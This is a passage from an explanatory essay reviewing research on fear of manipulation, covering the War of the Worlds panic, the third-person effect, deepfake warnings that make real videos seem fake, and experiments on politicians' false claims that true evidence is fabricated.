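Much of the evidence for a panic comes from the Princeton psychologist Hadley Cantril. According to Origins' *Orson Welles’s “War of the Worlds” Radio Broadcast*, he estimated that six million people heard the play, that 1.7 million of them took it for news, and that 70 percent of those were frightened. That is about 1.2 million people, or one listener in five. The audience may have been much smaller. Snopes' *War of the Worlds* reports that a ratings service found only 2 percent of its respondents listening to Welles that night.

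Fear is also different from panic. Bartholomew and Goode cite the sociologist David Miller, who looked for signs that listeners had acted on their fear, such as by fleeing, and found few. Cantril had counted much normal activity that evening as part of the panic. Callers did jam telephone lines in New York and some other cities. But Socolow points out in *The Hyped Panic Over 'War of the Worlds'* that the famous picture of a farmer waiting for the Martians with a gun was staged for *Life* magazine.

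Newspapers had a motive to exaggerate, because radio was taking over their role as a source of news. Poynter's *Threatened by radio, newspapers exaggerated War of the Worlds panic* summarises this argument by Socolow and his co-author Jefferson Pooley, who conclude that almost nobody was fooled. They rely partly on Frank Stanton, an executive at CBS, which broadcast the play. He recalled that most people hadn't heard it and that those who had took it as a prank, but CBS had its own reasons to play the episode down. Some listeners were certainly frightened, so "almost nobody" may go too far, but the lack of evidence that people fled is hard to reconcile with nationwide panic.

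Claims that fear of AI is destroying public trust need the same check. A survey in which most people say they are worried is like Cantril's count of frightened listeners. It doesn't show whether the people surveyed have stopped voting, reading the news or believing genuine recordings.

According to Pacific Standard's *Invaders in Our Living Room*, a *New York Times* writer was worrying about the "unconscious hypnotism" of radio listeners four days after the broadcast. Most Americans hadn't heard the play, and few of those who heard it took any action. But for decades, long after any fear of Martians had passed, people believed that a radio programme had sent others running into the streets.

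## Surveys and experiments on believing that others are being manipulated

The third-person effect is the tendency to think that others are more easily influenced than oneself. For example, someone may be sure that a radio play sent other people running into the streets, but that they would never have fallen for it themselves. Similarly, a voter may be confident that chatbots are changing her neighbours' minds but that none has changed her own.

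Such a belief can affect the person who holds it, whether or not the message sways anyone. Researchers call this effect presumed influence. Suppose the voter's candidate narrowly loses, and she thinks chatbots talked thousands of people into supporting the winner. Perhaps they persuaded nobody, but she now has a reason to consider the election unfair, even if the votes were counted honestly. *The presumed influence of election misinformation on others reduces our own satisfaction* (Nisbet, Mortenson and Li, 2021) connects this reaction to research on procedural justice, which finds that people accept decisions they dislike if they think the process was fair.

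Most research on presumed influence in politics concerns misinformation from any source, rather than AI specifically. The same reasoning should apply to AI, but the effects could be larger or smaller. People can't see a chatbot's hidden instructions the way they can see a false news story.

### Low opinions of strangers

In *People believe misinformation is a threat because they assume others are gullible*, Altay and Acerbi (2023) asked 300 British and 302 American adults how well different people could spot false news. On a scale from 1 to 7, the British participants gave themselves an average of 5.1, their friends and family 4.2, and people in general 3.5. The American averages were nearly the same. Altogether, 77 percent thought people in general were more vulnerable to misinformation than they were themselves.

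Some of them were probably right, since they were volunteers on a research website and the typical participant had a bachelor's degree. But their poor opinion of everyone else is hard to reconcile with the evidence that most people are good at recognising false news.

The gap between people's ratings of themselves and of others predicted their worry about misinformation more reliably than anything else in the survey, including dislike of new technology and a belief that the world is dangerous. The correlation was modest, about 0.3 in both countries, and all five factors together explained only a tenth of the variation in worry. How people rated their friends and family made no significant difference, so the worry was mainly about strangers, whose reasons for changing their minds people have to guess.

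In March 2020, Nisbet and colleagues surveyed 2,474 Americans to see whether people who believe misinformation influences others are less satisfied with democracy. Participants rated how much false or misleading news influenced them and how much it influenced other voters, then answered three questions about how well American democracy was working. People who were one standard deviation more convinced that misinformation influenced others were 0.22 standard deviations less satisfied with democracy, after controlling for other factors, including how much they thought it influenced them personally. This belief accounted for just under 5 percent of the variation in satisfaction, and the pattern was the same for Democrats, Republicans and independents.

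On the whole, people who followed political news closely were more satisfied with democracy. But among Democrats and independents, close followers were also more convinced that misinformation swayed other voters. Nisbet and colleagues think the news is the likely reason, because the number of American television stories mentioning misinformation more than tripled between 2015 and 2019.

The title of Nisbet and colleagues' article says that the belief "reduces" satisfaction, but a single survey can't show that. The influence might run the other way. People who are already unhappy with American politics may blame misinformation when millions of others keep voting for it. Or a third factor, such as hostility to the other party, might make people both unhappy with democracy and inclined to think that party's voters are dupes. All three accounts predict the same correlation, and Nisbet and colleagues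 acknowledge in the article that they can't make strong claims about which way the influence runs.

### Polls on being fooled by AI

*Researchers Assess Origins of Public Concerns About AI* (Iyer, 2024) describes a 2024 survey of 1,000 Americans in which four in five had some concern about AI misinformation shaping that year's election. Those who consumed more news about AI were significantly more concerned, especially if they got their news from television. Having used tools such as ChatGPT made no significant difference. This suggests that the concern came more from news coverage than from experience with AI, although worried people may also seek out more news about it.

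More recently, pollsters have asked people directly about their experience. Rafferty (2026), in *40% of voters say they've been fooled by AI ads this campaign*, reported a Scripps News/Talker Research poll three weeks before the American midterm elections. An updated version of the article raised the figure to 43%.

The true share of voters who were deceived could be higher or lower than 40 percent. Anyone who was completely fooled will answer no, because voters can only report a deception they have discovered. Others may answer yes only because they have heard that AI advertisements are everywhere. Being fooled by an advertisement also doesn't mean that it changed someone's vote. But the answers do show that many people will admit to having been deceived, so the third-person effect doesn't stop everyone from seeing their own weaknesses.

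Another October survey, for a foundation linked to the trade association of American political consultants, found that voters were uncomfortable with the most public-facing uses of AI in campaigns (Greenwood, 2026, *Voters Aren't Comfortable With the Most Public-Facing Uses of AI In Politics*). A person can dislike a practice without thinking it works or having been deceived by it.

Trust in official information was low at the same time. PBS News' *As midterms approach, new poll finds that few Americans trust campaigns* (2026) reports that majorities had little or no trust in what the federal government told them about elections and politics, foreign affairs or the environment, and that Americans had become more sceptical over the previous few years. These polls show that worry about AI was common while trust was low, but not that the worry caused the distrust. Americans had many other reasons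 to distrust their government, and the PBS News poll found distrust on subjects that have little to do with AI.

### The same people through an election

Following the same people over time gives better evidence, because researchers can see whether someone's satisfaction with democracy falls when her beliefs about others change. Chloe Mortenson, Erik Nisbet and Kelly Garrett did this in a 2026 study, which Northwestern University's *New Research Shows Perceptions of Online Misinformation May Undermine Satisfaction with Democracy* summarises. They distinguished two beliefs that people often confuse: that misinformation is widespread (its presumed prevalence) and that it changes people's minds (its presumed persuasiveness).

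The polling company YouGov questioned a panel of Americans every three weeks from September 2020 to January 2021. Of the 1,400 people who completed the first survey, about 670 completed all eight. Mortenson and colleagues analysed their answers with a fixed-effects model, which in simplified form is:

satisfaction = personal baseline + (b₁ × prevalence) + (b₂ × persuasiveness) + other factors

Each person's baseline covers everything about them that stays the same over the five months, such as their upbringing, education and general cynicism. The method compares each answer with that person's own average, which cancels out the baseline. The estimates of b₁ and b₂ therefore depend only on people whose answers change, and not on someone who always thinks misinformation is everywhere and always dislikes American democracy.

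When someone's rating of how widespread misinformation was rose by one point, their satisfaction with democracy fell by an average of 0.10 points. When their rating of how much it persuaded others rose by one point, their satisfaction fell by 0.13 points. This second relationship was strongest among liberals (0.25 points), weaker among moderates (0.09), and not significant among conservatives.

These results can't be explained by some people being gloomier than others about everything. But dissatisfaction could still lead to the belief, as Mortenson and colleagues acknowledge. Events could also have affected both. Between the first month and the fifth, Donald Trump lost the election and disputed the result, and a crowd attacked the Capitol. Watching this could have made the same person, with some reason, less satisfied with democracy and more convinced that lies work, without either change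 causing the other.

### Telling people that misinformation is rare

Researchers have to change the belief to find out whether it causes dissatisfaction. Mortenson and colleagues tried to change it in October 2022, just before the midterms and about a month before ChatGPT appeared. They randomly assigned American adults to see either no message or one of four infographics about online election misinformation, then asked how satisfied they were with democracy. After removing people who failed their checks, the researchers had 2,177 participants.

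| What the infographic said about misinformation | Satisfaction compared with no message | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Widespread and persuasive | −0.26 | 0.032 |
| Widespread but not persuasive | −0.26 | 0.027 |
| Rare but persuasive | −0.15 | 0.226 |
| Rare and not persuasive | −0.38 | 0.003 |

Satisfaction had a standard deviation of 1.8 points, so the three statistically significant drops are between about 0.14 and 0.21 standard deviations.

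Mortenson and colleagues had expected the last infographic to make people more satisfied with democracy. Instead, satisfaction dropped most after that one, though not significantly more than after the other three. The experiment suggests that messages about misinformation can lower satisfaction with democracy, but it doesn't show that they do so by making people believe misinformation is common or powerful. The infographics hardly changed those beliefs, accounting for 3.9 percent of the variation in how widespread people thought misinformation was and 1.2 percent in how persuasive they thought it was.

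The researchers offer three possible explanations. People who learn that misinformation isn't to blame for the state of American politics may conclude that something deeper is wrong. Participants may have disbelieved the reassuring infographic, which they rated as less credible than the others, and reacted against it. Or, after years of bad news, any mention of misinformation, even a reassuring one, may lower people's opinion of democracy.

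There may also be more mundane explanations. The control group saw no infographic, so one about some other election problem, such as long queues at polling stations, might have had the same effect. Only people who saw an infographic had to pass a comprehension check on it, so the groups may have differed by the time they answered the question about democracy. The researchers also made four comparisons without adjusting for the greater chance of a false positive. Under a common strict correction, which would require a p-value below 0.0125, the only significant result would be the drop after the reassuring infographic, which was also the only result that went against their prediction.

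### Alarmist and balanced articles

Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2024), in *Negative Downstream Effects of Alarmist Disinformation Discourse*, were more successful at changing what people believed. In May 2022, they ran an online experiment on disinformation (false information spread on purpose) with 1,790 Americans. One group read an alarmist article that described only the dangers. Another read a balanced article that cited the same research in almost the same words but added studies showing that few people see disinformation and that it has limited effects. A third group read nothing. Everyone then answered questions on seven-point scales.

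| Attitude | Alarmist article | Balanced article |
|---|---|---|
| Disinformation is a big problem | +0.17* | −0.81* |
| Satisfied with how US democracy works | −0.19* | 0.00 |
| Support for restricting online speech | +0.19* | +0.02 |
| Accept election results even if the winner used false claims | −0.10 | +0.08 |
| Support for open political debate | −0.10 | +0.01 |
| Support for democracy as a system | −0.03 | +0.04 |

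An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference from the group that read nothing.

The alarmist article made people slightly less satisfied with democracy. The drop was 0.19 points, equivalent to 19 in every 100 readers moving down one step on the scale while the rest stayed the same. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.01 to 0.37 points, so the true effect could be twice as large or practically zero. The article had no significant effect on whether people would accept an election result or on whether they thought democracy was a good system, which both matter more to a country's stability than how satisfied its citizens currently are.

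The balanced article greatly reduced the perceived threat without measurable harm, but this result is hard to reconcile with the theory of presumed influence. If believing in the threat made people dissatisfied, the balanced article should have raised satisfaction much more than the alarmist article lowered it, because it changed the perceived threat almost five times as much. But it didn't change satisfaction at all. Perhaps reassurance restores satisfaction more slowly than fear lowers it. An alarming article may also put people in a worse mood about politics, whatever they think about other voters.

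It is also unclear why a reassuring infographic did harm when a balanced article did not. The article had room to acknowledge the problem and give evidence about its limits, while the infographic contradicted most of what people had heard. People may trust a message less if they think it is hiding a problem than if it acknowledges the problem.

A later European experiment found that no kind of message affected satisfaction. *Too Much Alarmism?*, by Eberl, Heřmanová and colleagues, tested alarmist, balanced and reassuring messages about misinformation on about 2,300 people in each of two countries, Austria and the Czech Republic. The balanced message acknowledged the threat and emphasised what individuals could do about it. According to the preliminary results, the alarmist message made people see a greater threat to democracy and increased polarisation compared with the other two, while the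 reassuring message lowered the perceived threat. The balanced message made people readier to speak up against false claims, but it also reduced their trust in social networks.

This null result counts against the idea that alarm generally makes people dissatisfied with democracy, but it doesn't refute the American finding. If Eberl and colleagues divided each country's participants evenly among the three messages and a control group, each group had about 575 people, close to the group size in the American experiment. An effect as small as the American one could easily go undetected in groups of that size, though combining the data from both countries would make it easier to detect. The United States may also be unusual, because Americans constantly hear politicians of both parties accuse each other of spreading lies.

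### Warnings that make real videos look fake

A person can be unhappy with democracy and still believe every genuine recording she sees. *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes* (Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow, 2022) reports two online experiments from 2020 that measured belief in recordings directly.

For the first, they filmed an actor playing a politician who wanted to make doctors try essential oils on cancer patients before conventional medicine. They also made a deepfake of the same speech. Each of 1,396 people watched one of the two videos, and half saw a warning above it that computers could now convincingly make people appear to say things they had never said. Participants then rated how strongly they agreed that the video was a deepfake, from −3 (strongly disagree) to 3 (strongly agree).

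The warning raised suspicion of the deepfake by 0.5 points and of the real video by 0.73 points, without making people better at telling the two apart. It can't be said to have made them worse at this, because the difference between the two increases isn't statistically significant.

The second experiment used a genuine clip of a well-known politician, Mitt Romney. In a 2002 debate, he had promised to protect a woman's right to choose an abortion, an unusual position for a Republican. Ternovski and colleagues showed the clip to 1,925 people who knew his party, and again gave about half of them the warning. Almost 35 percent of those who were warned agreed that the clip was a deepfake, compared with 24 percent of those who were not. The warning raised the average rating by 0.26 points, or about 0.2 standard deviations.

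The warning also made people 14 percentage points less likely to say, when asked later, that Romney had ever supported women's access to abortion. When people were asked for any three facts about him, the share who mentioned a pro-choice position fell by only 3 points. As the Bayesian model predicts, the warning led people to reject true evidence, and some of them ended up with a false belief about Romney without seeing a fake of him.

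Placing the warning right above the video probably exaggerated this effect, because viewers may have taken it as a hint about that video. Ternovski and colleagues point out that people usually learn about deepfakes from the news and that more time may pass before they see a political video. Viewers of a television report on deepfakes get no such hint about a clip they come across three days later. But in daily life, people also hear far more than one warning.

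Other researchers have found similar general scepticism about text. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch cite several studies, including van der Meer and colleagues (2023), in which warnings made people find both true and false information less credible. Altay and Acerbi cite work by Hoes and colleagues (2022) in which people trusted the news less after seeing coverage of misinformation. Such scepticism does more harm than good in countries where most people get their news from fairly reliable sources, because nearly everything they learn to doubt is true.

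### Hacked elections and lost jobs

None of these experiments told people that AI was secretly steering voters. Two other lines of research come close to that fear. One concerns invisible interference with elections, and the other concerns AI.

Shandler, DeMattee and Schneier (2025), in *Cyberattacks Shake Voters’ Trust in Elections, Regardless of Party*, surveyed more than 3,000 American voters before and after the 2024 presidential election and showed them fictional but realistic news reports. Some reports described a cyberattack on election systems, others an attack on something unrelated, such as the power grid, and a control group saw a neutral report. News of an attack reduced trust in the election among supporters of both parties, even when the target was the power grid, although there is no evidence that anyone has ever broken into American voting machines and altered votes. Belief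 in an accurate count fell nearly twice as much among people who had voted on digital machines as among those who had voted by post.

Supporters of the losing side reacted most strongly, and two-thirds of Democratic voters became more sceptical of the result. People whose candidate has just lost often trust the count less anyway, so that figure is hard to interpret without comparing it with the figure for Democrats who saw the neutral report. The study was still under peer review when Shandler and colleagues described it.

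*The limits of cyberattacks in eroding political trust* (2024) reports a different result from another experiment on simulated cyberattacks. Attacks on critical infrastructure did not undermine people's trust in their government's ability to protect them, and in the United States they increased it, apparently by making people angry. Both findings could be correct, since an attack from outside may lead people to rally behind their government and still make them wonder whether a machine recorded their vote correctly. Fear of AI manipulation is less likely to rally people if they suspect that the government or a domestic company is behind the manipulation.

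The spread of suspicion from the power grid to voting machines suggests that fear of AI could also spread to vote counts, which chatbots don't touch, though people may keep the two subjects apart. *What citizens think threatens election integrity*, by Bernhard-Rump, describes German and Austrian surveys in which many people worried about foreign interference and manipulation on social media. Those worries were less closely related to overall trust in elections than doubts about the casting and counting of votes were. This is partly a matter of definition, since someone who thinks that officials miscount ballots already distrusts elections. Still, it suggests that a person can believe that AI has misled her fellow citizens and accept that officials counted their votes correctly. False claims about the vote itself are a more direct threat. *The Effects of Unsubstantiated Claims of Voter Fraud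 on Confidence in Elections*, by Berlinski, Doyle and colleagues, found after the 2018 midterms that such claims damaged trust in the election system.

The other parallel is a study of AI and jobs, *Perceiving AI as labor-replacing reduces democratic legitimacy and political engagement* (Granulo, Raff and Fuchs, 2026), which used survey data from 37,079 people in 38 European countries. Most saw AI as destroying more jobs than it creates, and those who did were less satisfied with democracy and less politically engaged with the technology, even after the researchers allowed for other differences. In experiments, 1,202 people in Britain and 1,200 in the United States read about a future in which AI either replaced jobs or created them. Those who read about lost jobs reported less trust in democracy and were less willing to get involved in decisions about AI.

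The experiments compared a pessimistic account with an optimistic one, so part of the difference may come from good news raising trust rather than bad news lowering it. According to a University of Vienna press release, AI had so far had little effect on jobs, and the study didn't examine the psychological mechanism.

Nobody in these scenarios was manipulating voters, yet the result looks similar to the effect of the alarmist article on disinformation. That makes it more plausible that many kinds of bad news temporarily lower people's opinion of democracy, and that believing others are being duped is only one way to produce the effect. If so, warnings about AI manipulation do some harm, but perhaps no more than warnings about AI and jobs.

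### How much, for how long, and what people do

Warnings seem to affect belief in particular recordings more than they do attitudes to democracy. In the deepfake experiments, suspicion of real videos rose by 0.2 to 0.5 standard deviations. Satisfaction with democracy fell by less than that in the American experiments, and did not fall significantly in the European one. This may be because people judging a video of an unfamiliar politician have little to go on except the video and the warning, whereas most adults have spent years forming an opinion of their country's democracy.

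Jungherr and Rauchfleisch think repeated warnings could have a larger cumulative effect than an experiment with one article can detect. Their participants already rated disinformation as a problem at 5.6 out of 7 before reading anything, which left little room for another alarming article to raise that figure. Years of earlier coverage might already have caused most of the damage.

But the effects of alarmist articles can't simply add up. If each one permanently lowered satisfaction by 0.19 points, 16 of them would take a reader from the middle of the seven-point scale to the bottom. Many Americans have read far more than 16, and they aren't all at the bottom, so most of the effect must fade, or later articles must have less effect than the first. The balanced article is also evidence against a large hidden effect, because it greatly reduced the perceived threat without raising satisfaction.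 If years of alarm had been holding satisfaction down, it should have risen at least a little, unless recovery takes longer than the few minutes the experiment allowed.

These experiments didn't run long enough to measure how quickly the effects fade, since participants generally answered the questions soon after seeing the message. The eight-wave panel covered five months, but it tracked how beliefs and satisfaction changed together and couldn't show how long the effect of any one warning lasted.

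Survey answers are also an uncertain guide to behaviour. In a second pair of surveys by Altay and Acerbi, people who were more worried about misinformation said they were more willing to share alarmist headlines about it. Sharing them would help spread the fear, but Altay and Acerbi cite research in which very few people who said they would share a headline did so when they had the chance.

Chatbots persuaded people much less in ordinary use than in paid survey sessions, and warnings about chatbots may also have less effect outside surveys. There is evidence of such a gap for messages meant to build trust. Scimex's *For sceptical US conservatives, public information campaigns did not increase trust* describes a field experiment with conservative voters in Texas during the 2024 election. Similar messages had produced large gains in survey experiments, but the real campaign didn't raise turnout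 or general confidence in elections. A message, whether reassuring or frightening, may do much less when it has to compete for a voter's attention than when she is paid to read it.

The best evidence on behavior comes from Donald Trump's repeated claims to supporters that the 2020 election had been stolen, a stronger source of distrust than a news article. If suspicion keeps people from voting, it should have done so in Georgia's two Senate runoffs in January 2021, which followed those claims. *Trump's election fraud allegations linked to temporary decline in voter turnout* (Dolan, 2024) reports a study that found a modest, temporary drop in turnout.

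## Experiments on falsely calling true evidence fake

A politician who calls a genuine recording fake is usually trying to survive a scandal, which is a narrower aim than attacking an entire institution by claiming that an honest election was rigged. In *Deep Fakes*, the law professors Chesney and Citron (2019) called the benefit of falsely dismissing real evidence the liar's dividend. They predicted that it would grow "in proportion to success in educating the public" about deepfakes. If they are right, warning people about deepfakes also makes a guilty person's denial more believable.

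Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*, propose two ways a politician's false denial of a true story could work. The politician can spread uncertainty by saying that nobody knows what is true any more, or rally supporters by saying that enemies invented the story to destroy him.

Spreading uncertainty makes people think fakes are more common, as the accused minister's talk of deepfakes did. Rallying supporters gives them a reason to stay loyal whatever they think of the evidence. It could also change what a careful viewer believes, because a politician who names an enemy is pointing to someone with a motive to fake the evidence, and Harris argued that such a motive makes a fake more likely.

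### Denying a written report

Schiff and colleagues ran five online experiments with 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Each participant learned about a real scandal in which one of four former politicians had made offensive or embarrassing remarks. The politicians were the Democrats Jesse Jackson and John Murtha and the Republicans Todd Akin and Tim James. Most participants read a transcript, but in two of the experiments about half watched a video of around ten seconds instead.

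In four of the experiments, some participants then saw no response from the politician and others saw a denial. The researchers wrote the denials, borrowing from what real politicians have said in similar trouble. In the uncertainty version, the politician called the story false and misleading and said how hard it is to know what's true these days. In the rallying version, he blamed political opponents. Participants then rated how much they agreed that they would support, defend, vote for and donate to the politician, and the researchers combined the ratings into one score.

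| Evidence and date | Gain from the uncertainty denial | Gain from the rallying denial |
|---|---|---|
| Text, February 2021 | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| Text, November 2022 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| Text, four experiments pooled | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| Video, February 2021 | not significant | not significant |
| Video, November 2022 | not significant | 0.14 |

The gains are measured in standard deviations, relative to giving no response. In the February 2021 experiment, 44 percent of people who read the transcript and saw no response said they wouldn't support the politician, compared with 32 to 34 percent of those who also read a denial. In the November 2022 experiment, the share was 58 percent without a response and about 49 percent with a denial.

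The denials seem to have softened opposition more than they created new supporters. The *Supporting Material for "The Liar's Dividend"* reports that in November 2022, 72 percent of people from the opposing party strongly rejected supporting a politician who stayed silent. That fell to 55 percent after the uncertainty denial and 59 percent after the rallying one. But the share who said they would support him never rose much above 6 percent. Softer opposition may still help a politician in trouble, because people who disapprove less strongly are probably less likely to demand a resignation.

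Schiff and colleagues expected the rallying denial to work best on the politician's own party and the uncertainty denial to work best on independents, who have no party loyalty. Rallying raised support by 0.28 standard deviations in the politician's own party, but also by 0.17 in the opposing party, where a backlash seemed possible. Independents responded to the uncertainty denial no more than the politician's own party did. The two denials therefore seem more like two wordings with much the same effect than like separate psychological routes.

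The evidence is less clear on whether people stopped believing the scandal. In three of the experiments the denials had no significant effect on belief, but the researchers asked whether participants believed "the story about the politician", which after a denial could mean either the scandal or the denial. In the last experiment, which used only text, they quoted the offensive words and asked whether the politician had really said them. Of those who saw no response, 44 percent thought so, compared with 36 percent after the uncertainty denial and 35 percent after the rallying denial.

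The politician's lie led eight or nine fewer readers out of every 100 to accept a true report. The rallying denial reduced belief as much as the uncertainty denial did, as one would expect if naming an enemy makes it more plausible that the report was fabricated. But this is one experiment with one wording. Support could also rise without any change in belief, for example if people like a politician who fights back or shares their dislike of the press.

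### Whether talk of fakes adds anything

Chesney and Citron use "liar's dividend" to mean only the extra benefit that liars get from public awareness of fakes. Politicians could say "I never said that" long before anyone had heard of deepfakes, so comparing a denial with silence can't isolate that extra benefit.

An October 2021 experiment by Schiff and colleagues came closest to isolating the effect of mentioning misinformation. The 2,996 participants read about one of the scandals and then saw the uncertainty denial, a plain denial that didn't mention misinformation, or an apology based on Murtha's real one. The uncertainty denial produced 0.10 standard deviations more support than the apology, while the plain denial did not do significantly better than the apology. The direct test of the effect of mentioning misinformation compares the two denials, and the uncertainty denial was ahead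 by only 0.06 standard deviations (p = 0.167), a gap that could easily be due to chance.

Schiff and colleagues offer two interpretations of this result. Liars may gain no more today than they always did, or plain denials may also work better than they used to because readers now think of fake news without prompting. These data can't show which is right, because the experiment can't be run on the public of an earlier decade.

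Evidence on whether fear of fakes makes the denials work better is weak and mixed. According to the supporting material, people who said the uncertainty denial had raised their support were more worried about fake news, and more confident that they could spot it, than those who said it hadn't. The greater worry fits Chesney and Citron's prediction. But among people from the opposing party, the rallying denial worked better on those who knew less about deepfakes, which points the other way.

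Both findings come from exploratory comparisons between groups of people who may also differ in many other ways. A proper test would warn a random half of the participants about deepfakes, show everyone the same scandal, and measure whether a denial helps the politician more among those who were warned. Neither Ternovski and colleagues, who tested only warnings, nor Schiff and colleagues, who tested only denials, combined the two.

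### The disagreement about video

Chesney and Citron worried mainly about recordings, where the American evidence for a liar's dividend is weakest. In three of the four tests with video, the politician did not gain significantly from calling the clip a deepfake. In February 2021, both denials worked significantly better against the transcript than against the video of the same remark.

The exception was the rallying denial in November 2022. By then, the share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes had fallen from 22 to 8 percent, so the claim may have sounded more plausible. The experiment also took place just after the midterm elections, when partisan feeling was high. It used a different survey company, and about 96 percent of participants passed both attention checks, compared with 44 percent in February 2021. Any of these differences could explain the change, or it could be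 chance.

The contrast between text and video is less clear than it looks, for two reasons. First, the politician only had to say that a story was false to deny a text report, but to deny a video he had to say that someone had built a deepfake, which is a bolder claim. Second, the video tests weren't precise enough to rule out a gain. For the uncertainty denial against video in November 2022, the estimate in the supporting material is 0.06 standard deviations on a version of the score that leaves out donations. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −0.04 to 0.17, so the true effect could be zero or as large as the average effect against text.

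Grohmann, Halle and Appel, in *Deepfake! A Liar’s Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, thought it was too early to conclude that video is safe from false denials. In early 2024 they showed 182 people in Germany, most of them students, a genuine clip of one of two American state politicians, a Republican and a Democrat, slurring through a speech. Participants imagined coming across the clip on social media, along with a claim that the speaker was drunk. They then read an invented statement in which the politician either called the video a deepfake or apologised.

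The deepfake claim worked much better than the apology. Participants who read the claim rated the politician's leadership ability 1.22 points higher on a seven-point scale. They also rated the video as more likely to be manipulated, by 0.94 points on a scale from 1 ("not technically manipulated") through 4 ("undecided") to 7 ("technically manipulated"). After the claim, the average rating for the Democrat's clip was 4.12, so the lie left people unsure whether it was manipulated. The average for the Republican's clip was 5.21.

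This conflicts with the American results, especially as Grohmann and colleagues used an uncertainty denial, the kind that failed against video both times Schiff and colleagues tried it. The most obvious difference is what each team compared the denial with. Schiff and colleagues' video experiments used silence, which leaves viewers to make up their own minds, while Grohmann and colleagues used an apology, which confirms the accusation. The gap between a denial and an apology therefore combines any benefit of denying with any harm from confessing, so it may overstate the liar's dividend.

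Grohmann and colleagues' own analysis suggests that the confession matters a lot. They estimated that 0.20 points of the 1.22-point gap, or about a sixth, came from participants thinking that the video was fake. The nature of the scandal may explain some of the rest. Viewers can judge an offensive remark from the video alone, but a slurred speech could be the result of tiredness, illness or medication, so an apology may tell them more than the clip did. The scale also measured how reliable, decisive and capable of strong leadership the politician seemed, and people may see someone who apologises as weak.

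Still, the apology can't be the whole explanation. Schiff and colleagues also compared a denial with an apology in their October 2021 experiment, and found a gain of only 0.10 standard deviations. In Germany the gap was about one standard deviation. The October experiment used text, which should have made denials work better. Something else about the scandals, the questions or the participants must have made a big difference.

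Grohmann and colleagues suggest that familiarity explains the different results. According to them, participants in the American experiments found half of the videos somewhat familiar, and people tend to believe what they have encountered before. Their German participants were much less likely to know the clips or the politicians. This is plausible, but the same scandals produced a clear liar's dividend when Americans read about them, so familiarity would have to make people much more resistant to false claims of fakery when they watch a clip than when they read its transcript.

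The German participants also couldn't vote for either politician, belonged to neither party, and were judging slurred speech in what was presumably a foreign language for most of them. They might therefore have relied heavily on what the politician said. American voters can also draw on party loyalty and years of news coverage. And by 2024 the public had heard much more about deepfakes than in 2021, which may have made the excuse more believable everywhere.

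The two teams' results are compatible if calling a genuine video a deepfake can make viewers doubt it when they have never heard of the person shown, but rarely wins much support for a politician they already know. Neither team tested this explanation directly. A better experiment would show the same unfamiliar clip to voters in the politician's own state and compare a deepfake claim with silence, a plain denial and an apology.

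All these participants answered before the spring of 2024, when convincing fake videos were harder to make than they are now. Viewers who have since made such videos on their own phones may more readily believe a claim that a real video is a deepfake. The finding that false denials work poorly against video is therefore the most likely to be out of date.

### When someone else calls the video fake

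An accused politician has an obvious reason to lie, and viewers can allow for that, but they may be less careful if the false claim seems to come from a neutral source. Hameleers and Marquart (2023) tested this in *It's Nothing but a Deepfake!*. All 788 Dutch participants watched a real video in which Frans Timmermans, then a senior European Union official, spoke in favour of the EU's climate programme. Some then read an invented fact-check that said the video contained inaccurate claims, others read one that called it a deepfake made by the "climate lobby", and the rest saw no fact-check at first.

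Both false fact-checks made the genuine video seem less credible. In a pilot with 108 people, those who saw no fact-check rated the video's credibility 4.37 out of 7 on average, compared with 3.84 after the accusation of inaccuracy and 3.78 after the deepfake accusation. Both also lowered credibility significantly in the main experiment. Three days later, participants who had read a false fact-check still found the video less credible than those who had not.

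That persistence matters because Schiff and colleagues showed participants the denials right after the scandal and measured the effect immediately, which they admit may exaggerate the real-life effect. Hameleers and Marquart also withheld the fact-checks from some participants until the second survey. Those participants then rated the video even lower than people who had read a fact-check right after watching it, so a false accusation can evidently do damage even when people see it late.

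The fact-checks reduced belief in the video even though participants rated their credibility at about 3.6 out of 7 on average, slightly below the middle of the scale. Participants found the deepfake accusation less credible than the accusation of inaccuracy, but it reduced belief in the video just as much. This fits the Bayesian model, in which even a doubtful claim that a video is fake can lower belief in it somewhat.

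In the first survey, the accusations reduced the video's credibility most among people who thought climate change was urgent, so they didn't work by confirming people's existing opinions. Those who disagreed with Timmermans may have already distrusted the video and had less trust to lose. Although the false fact-checks made the video less credible, they had no effect on support for the climate programme.

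The exact numbers may not be reliable, because two groups who had watched the same video and read nothing else also differed significantly in how credible they found it. This suggests that chance differences between the groups were not small. The result also isn't quite the liar's dividend, in which belief in fakes protects a dishonest politician. Timmermans had done nothing wrong in the video, so the same belief could instead harm a truthful politician by helping an opponent discredit an honest speech.

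### Gains for the liar without a loss of trust

Chesney and Citron feared that false denials would also erode the general trust that democracy depends on. The experiments give little support for this. In the four experiments that compared a denial with silence, Schiff and colleagues asked participants whether they trusted the media and thought it reported the news fairly. Neither denial significantly changed the answers, whether the scandal appeared as text or video. Grohmann and colleagues asked the same two questions and found no significant difference between the deepfake claim and the apology.

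One result from the October 2021 experiment seems inconsistent with this. Trust in the media was 0.12 standard deviations lower after the uncertainty denial than after the apology. But it was also 0.09 lower after the plain denial, which didn't mention misinformation. The apology probably raised trust, an explanation Schiff and colleagues credit to a reviewer. A politician who apologises confirms that the journalists got the story right.

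A liar can therefore gain without general trust falling, so the two harms need separate evidence. An experiment in which a false denial protects a politician doesn't show that the public is losing faith in the news, and politicians may still get away with lying when polls show steady trust in the media. In the last of the American experiments, a denial persuaded eight or nine readers in every 100 to stop believing a true report, but their trust in the media hardly changed, so a survey of general trust would have missed the effect.

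These null results have limits. Trust in the media had little room to fall, since only 23 to 33 percent of the Americans who saw no denial said they trusted the media. Participants also saw only one or two scandals each, and a single denial about a half-forgotten remark is minor compared with a lifetime's experience of the news. Grohmann and colleagues did find that people who thought the genuine video was manipulated trusted the media less, with a correlation of −0.20. Doubting one video may make people doubt the news, but people who already distrust the news are probably also quicker to see manipulation, and the experiment can't separate these explanations.

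Grohmann and colleagues raise the possibility that claims of fakery lose credibility with repetition until they start to hurt the person making them. A politician who has been caught falsely calling three genuine videos fake may find that nobody believes him about the fourth, even if it really is a deepfake.

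## Recorded cases in politics, war and the courts

Real cases can show people doubting a genuine recording and what happened afterwards, with more at stake than in any survey experiment, but they can't show what would have happened if people had believed the recording. Well-known cases are also a biased sample, because people are more likely to remember a doubted video if a coup followed.

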